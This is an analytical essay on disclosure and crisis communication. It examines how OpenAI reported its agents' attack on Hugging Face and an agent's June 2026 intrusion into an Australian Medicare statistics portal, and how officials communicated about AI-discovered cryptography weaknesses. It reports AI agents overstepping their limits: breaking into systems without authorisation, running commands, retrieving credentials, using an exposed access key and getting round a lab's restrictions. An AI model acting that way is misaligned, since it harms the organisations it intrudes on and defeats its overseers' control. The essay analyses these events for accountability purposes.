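Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe ran three experiments for *Softening the Blow* (2014), which compared the effects of a company disclosing its own bad news with those of a third party disclosing it. People trusted the company more and were more willing to choose it when it disclosed the news itself. The benefit was greatest for companies that started with a poor reputation.

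The benefit may depend on the audience not seeing disclosure as a tactic. In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams found that the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors what the other side was doing. OpenAI met this kind of criticism in July, when the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called its statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

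### Matching the response to the blame

Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory covers what an organisation should say in a crisis, whoever breaks the news. In *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007), Coombs argues that the more responsibility people think an organisation bears, the more it should accept. He says that before trying to protect its reputation, it should tell people how to protect themselves and show concern for those affected.

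| Type of crisis | Example | Blame | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | A natural disaster or a false rumour | Little | Information and concern; denial if a rumour is false |
| Accident | An unforeseen equipment failure | Some | Explain the lack of intent or control |
| Preventable | Human error or knowingly taking a risk | A great deal | Apologise and compensate |

An organisation with a history of similar crises or a bad reputation moves towards the bottom of the table, so an accident calls for the same response as a preventable crisis.

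The evidence supports the part about blame better than the part about matching. *Effects of Attributed Responsibility and Response Strategies on Organizational Reputation* (Liang Ma and Mengqi Zhan, 2016) combined the results of earlier studies. The more responsible people held an organisation, the worse they tended to think of it, with a correlation of −0.54 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation between using the recommended response and reputation was only 0.23. If ratings follow a bell curve and the two groups are the same size, this means that about 68 per cent of people who saw the recommended response would rate the organisation above the average rating from people who saw a different one.

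*Restoring Reputations in Times of Crisis*, by An-Sofie Claeys, Verolien Cauberghe and Patrick Vyncke (2010), reports an experiment with 316 people that combined each of three types of crisis with each of three types of response. Apologising and making amends worked best overall, and matching the response to the crisis made no significant difference. *Crisis Response and Crisis Timing Strategies, Two Sides of the Same Coin*, by Claeys and Cauberghe (2012), found that the wording mattered less if the organisation had itself disclosed the crisis. In that case it could simply give the facts.

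In its July statement, OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face mostly as an accident, stressing that the models had found a previously unknown flaw and were pursuing a narrow goal. OpenAI thanked Hugging Face but did not apologise, whereas Hugging Face had apologised to its own users for any disruption. Once the August reports showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings, the attack looked much more preventable. By Coombs's theory, OpenAI then owed Hugging Face an apology and some form of compensation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had already asked for computing resources worth $100 million to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

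### Do invented scandals tell an AI lab much?

In these experiments, the organisation or the crisis is usually fictional. Participants read one or two short texts and answer straight away. Nothing they own is at risk, and they have no reason to follow the story for six weeks, as lawmakers and journalists did in this case.

Shelley Wigley's *Telling Your Own Bad News* (2011) compared press coverage of public figures who revealed their own affairs, such as the television host David Letterman, with coverage of others whom the press exposed, such as the golfer Tiger Woods. Those who spoke first received fewer and more favourable stories. The scandals differed in other ways, so the gap cannot all be due to who spoke first, but the result is consistent with the experiments.

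The experiments also assume that the company knows what it has done. On 16 July, OpenAI could not have disclosed its part in the attack, because it had not yet connected the attack to its agents. It disclosed its part on 21 July, before anyone else had publicly identified the agents as its own. The experiments do not test this situation, in which the victim announces a crisis and the company responsible later discloses the cause.

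They also compare self-disclosure with exposure by someone else and leave out the possibility that nobody ever finds out. Suppose that speaking first costs a company S in lost reputation, that exposure costs E, and that the chance of exposure is p. On reputation alone, speaking first pays only if

pE > S

If exposure does twice as much damage as speaking first, self-interest favours speaking first only when the chance of exposure is more than half. The experiments show that exposure does more damage, but they do not estimate how likely it is. Exposure was likely for the wiki messages, because they were on public sites under names that included "OpenAI", and after July people were looking for them. When misbehaviour never leaves a lab's own network, exposure may be very unlikely, so self-interest gives the lab much less reason to disclose such misbehaviour.

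The calculation also leaves out the people affected. Hugging Face needed to know which login details to cancel, whether or not telling it damaged OpenAI's reputation.

### OpenAI's reasons for investigating first

OpenAI had reasons to wait before publishing everything. On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report when the review was complete. Some of the flaws the agents had exploited needed repairing first, and publishing details could have helped other attackers. Early descriptions of the attack were also incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had entered four accounts on other companies' services during the attack, a fact it had not mentioned a week earlier. It said it had found nothing else as severe, but it did not mention the wiki.

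These reasons justify delaying the full report, but not the first notice. OpenAI published preliminary findings two days after the alert and continued investigating for five weeks, which shows that the two can be separate. The notice would have been better if it had mentioned that OpenAI was checking for earlier warnings. OpenAI knew about the repairs of early July, and readers who learned of them only in late August could reasonably wonder what else it had left out.

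The experiments offer some support for this approach, since an organisation that speaks first seems to need little more than the facts. However, participants usually see one finished account. They do not see the number of attackers grow from "one or two" to 700, so the studies cannot show whether an organisation keeps the credit for speaking early when worse news keeps coming out. Sandman advises leaving room for better news later, so OpenAI could have warned that many more agents and other companies' services might be involved.

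The case for delaying disclosure is much weaker for the wiki episode. The agents had stopped by early July, and OpenAI could have published a short notice without explaining how they had got around its restrictions. When Reuters asked about the wiki, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company could not respond to a report it had not seen. But OpenAI did not need the researchers' report to find out whether its staff already knew about the agents, and it confirmed the episode within a day of publication.

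## OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal, 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and found a break-in that nobody had noticed at the time. In June 2026, one of its agents had got into a website belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that administers Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the agency by email in September.

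On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They show what happened to the email after it arrived, which most organisations never publish. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published by the Australian Computer Society, uses the messages to work out who knew what and when.

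### From 19 June to 24 September

OpenAI had asked the agent to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent used an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of public ones. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), which publishes health statistics. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where anyone can download figures on health spending.

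The table gives dates in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Most come from Information Age. The dates of contacts with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and with OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
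| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency tells ASD, which handles national cyber security | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
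| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

News reports often put the gap between the access and the email at 84 days, as in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). That figure counts from the American date of the access, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. The gap was 83 days when both dates are given in the same country's time.

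### OpenAI's delay and the government's

For up to 54 of those 83 days, OpenAI had records of the access but had not noticed it. For at least another 29 days, its security team knew about the access but Services Australia did not. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and the government told the public 14 days after it arrived. OpenAI was therefore responsible for about two-thirds of the 43 days between 12 August and the public announcement, and the government for about a third.

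The 29-day delay is the hardest part to defend. In July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face one day after its own monitoring raised an alert. The weakness the agent had used in the portal was still there in August, though the discovery may have seemed less urgent because the agent had left almost two months earlier. Services Australia had no warning that it needed to fix the weakness until 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", so other attackers might have found the same way in.

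Kwon said OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By early October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents, and it was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents.

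Despite the wait, the notice was incomplete and partly inaccurate. It was a five-paragraph email, and OpenAI later contradicted part of it. Kwon told the committee the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

Part of the government's 14-day delay was reasonable, because tip-offs can be wrong and announcing a flaw before fixing it invites attacks. By 14 September, staff were checking the claim and strengthening the system. However, this does not explain why the agency waited until 22 September to ask OpenAI for details. The email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, which could have sped up the checking.

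### An inbox for tip-offs

OpenAI sent the email to an address that Services Australia had set up for the public to report security problems. In OpenAI's defence, researchers normally use such an address to report flaws they find in a website. But OpenAI had to report that its own system had already used a flaw, which those researchers don't usually have to do.

Staff checked the inbox once a day. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, mid-morning on Wednesday in San Francisco, and nobody noticed it until Friday afternoon, 35 and a half hours later. Staff probably either missed it on Thursday or did not check the inbox that day. A phone call to the agency's security centre, which was open around the clock, could have avoided most of the delay.

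The news then spread slowly inside the government. On Monday 14 September Garrett McDonald, who ran the agency's cyber security, gave other technology executives an early warning about "a potential vulnerability". ASD heard on Tuesday. The news took another four days to reach the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, the bodies best placed to recognise that an AI agent breaking into a government system was a new kind of problem.

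On September 11, 2001, a regional office of the American aviation regulator took 15 minutes to tell headquarters that a plane was missing. The Australian delay was far longer but much less dangerous, because the agent was no longer in the system. The delays had a similar cause, since specialists dealt with the technical problem while people with wider responsibilities did not know about it. Services Australia could have told those people on Friday that it had received an unverified report of a flaw.

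OpenAI could also have told several parts of the government at once, and it had access to very senior people. Earlier in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who was then acting prime minister. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by then, but Altman may not have known. OpenAI's leaders had been unaware of earlier warnings when they handled the Hugging Face attack.

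### How the email described the break-in

OpenAI began its email by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI Model activity", according to *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026). It then explained that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" without a private account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created "a small test file".

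These details are fairly specific, and OpenAI also identified the affected page, so a security engineer could have started checking straight away. But OpenAI opened by describing a flaw in the agency's server and didn't mention until its second point that its model had used the flaw. An opening such as "one of our AI models broke into your Medicare statistics server in June" would have been harder to treat as routine.

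In the passages that Landymore quotes, OpenAI does not date the access, apologise or acknowledge that it had not authorised the model's actions. Nor does it ask for an urgent reply, though Landymore does not give the subject line. OpenAI recommended that the team responsible "investigate the vulnerability" and said it would be glad to brief them. The email was signed "Best" from the OpenAI Security Team, not a named person. Stoian (2026) reports in *Ironia OpenAI*, a Romanian news article, that AI had drafted the email.

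Services Australia seems to have treated the message much as OpenAI had presented it, as a vulnerability report. Staff spent the first working days establishing whether the vulnerability was real, and McDonald's warning to colleagues also referred to a vulnerability. They might have done the same after a blunter email. But an admitted intrusion would also have raised the question of what the intruder had done, and OpenAI was the obvious organisation to ask.

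### Who would announce it first

After the news reached the government's senior staff, some of them worried that OpenAI, which could publish whenever it liked, would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese announced it first, at a press conference in New York, after raising the matter with Altman there.

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and that the way it had done so was also unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information.

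Most people first heard of the incident from an angry prime minister, although OpenAI had volunteered the information that made the announcement possible. At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Research on self-disclosure suggests that OpenAI might have gained credit if it had told the public first. Its private notification did little for its reputation, because the public learned of the notification through a complaint that it had come late.

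OpenAI may have had reason to expect exposure. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, linked OpenAI to groups of agents that had probed AIHW and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Nobody has established whether the Medicare access was connected to that activity.

### Was it a hack?

Albanese called the access a hack and said the model had written files to an internal server. Marles said the agent had "scaled the fence", according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). OpenAI's account changed over 19 days.

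| | Email, 10 September | Press statement, 24 September | Public post, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model read | Parts of program files and settings; a list of files | Aggregate health statistics and internal file names | Internal files and aggregate statistics |
| What it wrote | A small test file | Not mentioned | Files |
| Login credentials | No evidence of access | Not mentioned | Retrieved |
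| Individuals' records | No evidence of access | No evidence of access | Not accessed |

OpenAI therefore told the public less on 24 September than it had told Services Australia two weeks earlier, which made Albanese's claim about the files look doubtful. Novaknown compared the claim with OpenAI's statement that day and called it the least independently supported part of the story. But OpenAI's email, which ministers released only later, had already described the model creating a file.

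The change in what OpenAI said about credentials is more serious, because an agency needs to know whether to replace them. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials. By 29 September, it was saying the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have discovered this in the meantime, in which case it would have been safer for the email to say "we are still checking whether the model accessed credentials".

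Before OpenAI published its fuller account, The Record, a cyber security news site, offered a more innocent explanation. It examined archived versions of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had allowed guest access. The portal's code sent requests for statistics to a guest service that needed no login. The agent might have used access that was open to everyone, and the files it wrote might have been chart images that the portal created automatically. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that he could not yet say whether this counted as a hack.

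That explanation fits badly with what OpenAI has since admitted. Asking for a chart does not normally involve running commands on the server or retrieving credentials, and a test file that the model created and read back does not seem like an automatic chart. Services Australia also confirmed a vulnerability, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them. "Hack" therefore seems a fair word for what the agent did, though it can suggest that a person intended the result.

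The word can also mislead people about how sensitive the data was. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. However, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) described it as containing private information. Someone who heard that an AI had "hacked Medicare" could easily have assumed that it had read patients' files.

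Nobody has reported evidence that it did. But this reassurance is based on OpenAI's account and on what the government believes. As of early October, neither had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders could not check exactly how the agent got in or what it wrote. Investigators also had not yet decided whether anyone had broken the law.

### Which incidents OpenAI reported

The Medicare portal was one of four Australian systems that OpenAI described in its post of 29 September. At the Victorian health department, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and the settings of a reporting system. In New South Wales, a crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool returned internal settings and logs to a model. At AIHW, agents retrieved statistics that seemed to be public, and tried but failed to get past access controls.

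OpenAI told the Victorian department on 10 September, the New South Wales bureau on 18 September, and AIHW only on 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. OpenAI said the AIHW activity had not met its disclosure thresholds, because the access seemed consistent with public use. It did not publish those thresholds.

This threshold is questionable. Even if an agent fails to get past a government agency's controls and no data is lost, the agency would want to know about the attempt so that it could check for others. As with the wiki episode, how OpenAI classified an incident affected who heard about it. A lab can promise to report every incident quickly and still tell nobody about cases below its own threshold.

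### An apology and a planned law

OpenAI apologised in a blog post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), five days after Albanese's announcement. It accepted that its models' access was unauthorised, and said it should have handled its response better and shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon repeated the apology in person before parliament's joint committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not attend, which Pearlman (2026) noted in the headline of *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

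OpenAI offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund. It also set up an Australian task force, which it expected to finish work by the end of the year, and promised to help develop ways for labs and governments to report such incidents. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reports that the changes Kwon described to the committee included immediate incident reporting. Kwon also said OpenAI would use the right channels so that several parts of a government would hear at once.

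These promises address the two clearest failures, the 29 days of silence and the choice of inbox. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps them, because only OpenAI knows when it discovers an incident. The documents tabled in Australia include an internal date for the discovery, but other countries may never get one.

The Australian government set up its own task force to investigate the breach and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. The home affairs department told agencies to take stock of their old computer systems, which was sensible regardless of what the agent had done, because a person could have used the same flaw. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. The government intends to introduce AI safety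 legislation in 2027. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting.

A legal duty could make companies report sooner. It would not by itself have prevented the delay inside the Australian government, which took nine days to pass OpenAI's report along internally. To prevent that, the law or the new regulator would also need to specify who receives reports at any hour and whom that person must tell.

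## The warnings about encryption, November and December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the American government announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Officials did not name the cryptography or the companies, so readers could not tell whether the weaknesses affected their bank accounts, their bitcoin or anything else they owned. By contrast, when OpenAI reported the break-in at the Medicare portal, it told Services Australia which page its agent had used.

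Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most websites, rely on mathematical problems that are easy to create but, as far as most experts knew, would take impractically long to solve.

A large quantum computer, if one is built, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematical problems, which should be too hard even for a machine like that. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, has approved post-quantum standards. The main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

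### From rumour to joint statement

The table shows when each piece of news appeared, in US Eastern time. No survey has yet asked people when they heard the news or from whom, so the dates show only when it was available to read.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-November | Rumours begin that AI has broken widely used encryption |
| 26 November | *Nature* publishes a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough |
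| 29 November | An Anthropic researcher posts a link to a new review group's website |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers on lattices, and the group finds no practical break |
| 2 December, by 1 p.m. | The National Security Agency (NSA) tells owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography |
| 2 December, by 3:19 p.m. | Officials say there is no immediate threat |
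| 2 December, late | Eight technology companies back the switch |
| 3 December | The Financial Times links the warning to findings by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 3 December, 5:33 p.m. | NIST says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards |
| 5 December, about 12:20 p.m. | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses |

The rumours had more than one origin. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, had written on his blog that labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some of their algorithms would break cryptography that was already in use. According to Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, much of the early talk looks like a misreading of Aaronson.

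But some information really was secret. Anthropic had shared unpublished results with several cryptographers, and in November Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), hosted a closed meeting about them. That detail comes from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

By late November, people on social media were falsely claiming that AI had broken RSA encryption. Others had heard that AI models were close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it did not concern RSA. Anyone who repeated only that he had seen such a result would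 have made the RSA rumour more believable.

Then Steve Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a cryptic post on X directing people to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes the irony that people took the existence of a group formed to give measured advice as evidence of catastrophe.

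The inference was reasonable because readers had little other information, and experts rarely form an incident group to report that nothing important has happened. A sentence saying that the results did not affect encryption in use would probably have helped, and Anthropic published one a day later.

### What Anthropic published on 30 November

An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude had found the results in the four papers. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

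The review group judged that the attack would take more computation than attacks cryptographers already knew. It would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. So even someone with a large quantum computer, which nobody has, would have no reason to use the attack.

Anthropic said the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", but that they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). By Monday evening the story seemed to be over, because the rumours about RSA were false and independent experts were calm. The experts were right about the papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI had also found something else, which they had reported privately to the government.

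### Two government texts on one day

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own. Its notice of 2 December was circulating by 1 p.m., when a story about it appeared on the technology site Slashdot (*NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The same day, the NSA signed a joint statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Its reassurance that officials saw no immediate threat was public by 3:19 p.m., when *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported it.

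| | The NSA's notice | The joint statement by the NSA and two other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Owners, operators and suppliers of National Security Systems, which handle classified and military information | Industry and the American people |
| Discoveries | They "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" | They "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" |
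| Danger | "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" | "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography" |
| Advice | "Immediately accelerate" the switch | Work together to upgrade "expeditiously" |

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The next day, a trade publication ran the headline *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

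### How both could be true

A threat can be significant without being immediate. The NSA was also describing the combined danger from the AI discoveries and future quantum computers, while the three bodies were assessing only recent advances in AI. They ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, which leaves open one that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away.

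The difference in audience matters because attackers can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA said in its notice that adversaries were already doing this. Suppose that information must stay secret for x years after someone sends it, that switching to new encryption takes y years, and that a practical attack is z years away. Some of the information is at risk if

x + y > z

For example, if an embassy needs four years to switch and its cables must stay secret for 25, the last cable sent under the old encryption must stay secret until year 29. If a practical attack arrives in year 10, an adversary can read that cable 19 years too early. The embassy should hurry, even though nobody can read its messages today. A shop that also needs four years to switch, but whose customers' login codes expire within minutes, would finish six years before the attack.

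These numbers are invented, and nobody has published an estimate of z for the undisclosed weaknesses. But they show how the NSA could tell one group to act at once and truthfully tell everyone else that there was no emergency.

Ordinary readers had good reasons to see a contradiction. The same agency had signed both texts on the same day, and both were public. Officials urged an "immediate" switch while denying an "immediate" threat, and did not put the explanation about stored messages next to the reassurance. They also used the Trump administration's term for AI, "SI" (short for "Super Intelligence"), which could make the discoveries sound stranger than they were.

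Journalists also mixed the texts together. That day, Matishak and Martin correctly reported that the NSA had aimed its guidance mainly at classified and military systems, but they attributed a phrase from the NSA's notice to all three bodies. The error did little harm, but it shows how quickly the distinction between the audiences was lost.

During the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear regulator contradicted itself because its engineers disagreed about the hydrogen bubble. There is no sign of a similar disagreement in 2026. Officials could have avoided most of the confusion by explaining in one document why classified networks had to move faster than everyone else.

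That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting the switch. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that called it an "extraordinary late-night" statement. The statement showed that the companies took the warning seriously, but its timing and the eight famous names could also make the news seem worse. Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, was already surprised by the NSA's warning, which he called "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

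The government may have acted before the explanation was ready. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that officials and labs had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, and that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

### Two findings merged into one

Within three days the public had heard about two discoveries, both involving Anthropic and both about cryptography.

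| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Published | 30 November | No |
| Cryptography affected | Post-quantum standards, in theory | Other cryptography now in use |
| Outside assessment | No practical break | "New" and "valid", but no immediate threat, according to a British official |
| What it means for the switch | Continue, and keep testing the new standards | Hurry |

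On 2 December, Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's papers. They noticed two clues that the agencies were not. The NSA had written "companies", in the plural, and its guidance had left the lattice standards unchanged.

The combined findings alarmed some people. In an online note on 3 December, Lovelace described AI firms boasting of solving hard mathematical problems and, in the process, cracking formulae that underpin cryptography. The note also mentioned advice to open a second bank account and keep cash at home.

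It could also make people too calm. The morning after the government's warning, Knodel concluded that "we are largely fine", mainly because the review group had found no practical break. But the group had assessed the published papers, not the discoveries that the companies had disclosed only to the government. Knodel treated the government's announcement as part of the planned move to post-quantum cryptography and did not discuss the private findings.

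The most harmful mistake would have been to think that the new standards were the broken ones. On Monday Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind them, and on Wednesday it urged everyone to adopt them as soon as possible. The advice was sensible, because encryption with a theoretical weakness is better than encryption that has a known practical weakness or that a quantum computer will eventually break. But an IT manager who had not heard of the undisclosed findings might well have decided to wait for better standards.

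In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the well-known security expert Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice for a related reason, pointing out that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.

NIST was in a good position to separate the two findings, but its statement of 3 December began with "recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA", as if they concerned one subject (NIST, 2026). The statement came more than 28 hours after the NSA's notice began to circulate. In it, NIST said it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. That answered Monday's question about lattices, but by then people were asking what was wrong with the cryptography they already used.

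### Experts try to fill the gap

Since no official would name the affected cryptography, other people tried to work it out. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected their guesses, some of which may have come from inside information:

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
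- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the warnings, which described a strategic priority and not an emergency.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, thought that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
- Schneier added to his earlier post that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one such curve, was "broken". He noted that cryptographers use this word differently from most people.

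Schneier's caveat matters because cryptographers may call a system broken when someone finds an attack faster than the system was supposed to allow. Suppose an attack should take 2¹²⁸ steps and someone finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is about 270 million times faster, but at a trillion steps a second it would still take about 40 billion years. A newspaper reader who sees that P-256 is "broken" will probably think thieves can empty bank accounts that night.

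Valsorda based his conclusion on the methods that the NSA told operators to find and remove, some of which are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. But the NSA did not say in its guidance that those methods were broken. It had not approved any of them for its most sensitive systems, so it would have had a reason to remove them even if nobody had discovered anything.

Prince and Joyce may not have disagreed much about the facts. A problem that will take years to fix can need work now without being an emergency. But Prince also wrote "This is no longer a drill", and Elon Musk posted that no cryptocurrency was safe, according to Newsroom America. Those posts were shorter and more frightening than anything Joyce had written.

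On the Thursday, British officials added some facts without revealing the method. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, and that it posed no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed the centre, and that the centre said the discovery concerned algorithms already in use, but not the post-quantum ones. People therefore learned some of the facts from Britain and the press two days before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed them.

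### Bitcoin falls and security shares rise

Owners of bitcoin authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, so they had a direct interest in the missing fact. The Rupture Brief gives these prices, some of them from Bitcoin Magazine:

| Time | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Close on Tuesday 1 December, the day before the warnings | about $59,600 |
| Saturday 5 December, just before the labs' statement | about $43,300 |
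| Within three minutes of the statement | nearly $44,700 |
| Mid-afternoon that day | about $43,200 |

Bitcoin therefore lost about 28 per cent in four days. The labs' reassurance won back less than a tenth of that, and only briefly.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that shares in cybersecurity companies soared in the same days, but gives no figures. The South African site TechCentral reported in a headline on 4 December that "quantum-safe" cryptocurrencies had surged. Investors thus seem to have acted on a fairly definite theory, selling something that depends on elliptic curves and buying things that might gain from a rush to replace them.

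The theory was plausible, but no official had confirmed it. Suppose investors thought that bitcoin would be worthless if its mathematics failed and would otherwise keep its old price. A 28 per cent fall would then mean they now saw a 28 per cent chance of failure. That probably overstates the chance they saw, because many people sell when they expect others to, whatever they think of the mathematics. Bitcoin's developers could also change its signatures before an attack became practical.

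The brief rally on Saturday is more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI said that there was no immediate threat to the public, but they didn't say whether elliptic curves were affected or what period "immediate" covered. Someone who plans to hold bitcoin for ten years needs to know both. The statement also confirmed that the weaknesses were real, so investors could reasonably find it both reassuring and worrying. We can't tell which reaction was stronger, because there are so few prices and other news might have moved them.

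The price falls also became news. 胡 (2026), in *在密码安全的岔路口，别让AI“误入歧途”*, a commentary from the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, cited the losses in bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency, as evidence that even rumours about cryptography can cause a considerable stir. Readers who could not judge the mathematics could still see the price, and might take its fall as a sign that someone knew something they did not.

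### The case for withholding details

The case for secrecy is strongest for the method of attack. Software companies usually fix a flaw before publishing its details, and the fix often takes days or weeks, but replacing cryptography takes years. In June, President Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish replacing theirs, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. If the labs published a working method in 2026, attackers could start developing it long before most organisations had switched.

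Naming the affected algorithms is less risky, but it would tell other labs which ones to examine with their own models. Two companies had separately found weaknesses within months, so a third might well find them with a hint. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. He writes that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it.

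Secrecy also explains why officials left so many wrong guesses uncorrected. If they had denied that RSA was affected but refused to comment on elliptic curves, people would have concluded that elliptic curves were affected.

Knodel argues more generally that "responsible communication means waiting to communicate". If everyone had waited for Anthropic's lattice papers, there would have been much less alarm in November. But this counts more against hinting at a result than against explaining it, because the rumours grew while people knew that a result existed but not what it was. In December, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly wrote that unless findings are too dangerous to release, it would be much better to publish them as ordinary open science than to hint at them vaguely.

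### The case against so much silence

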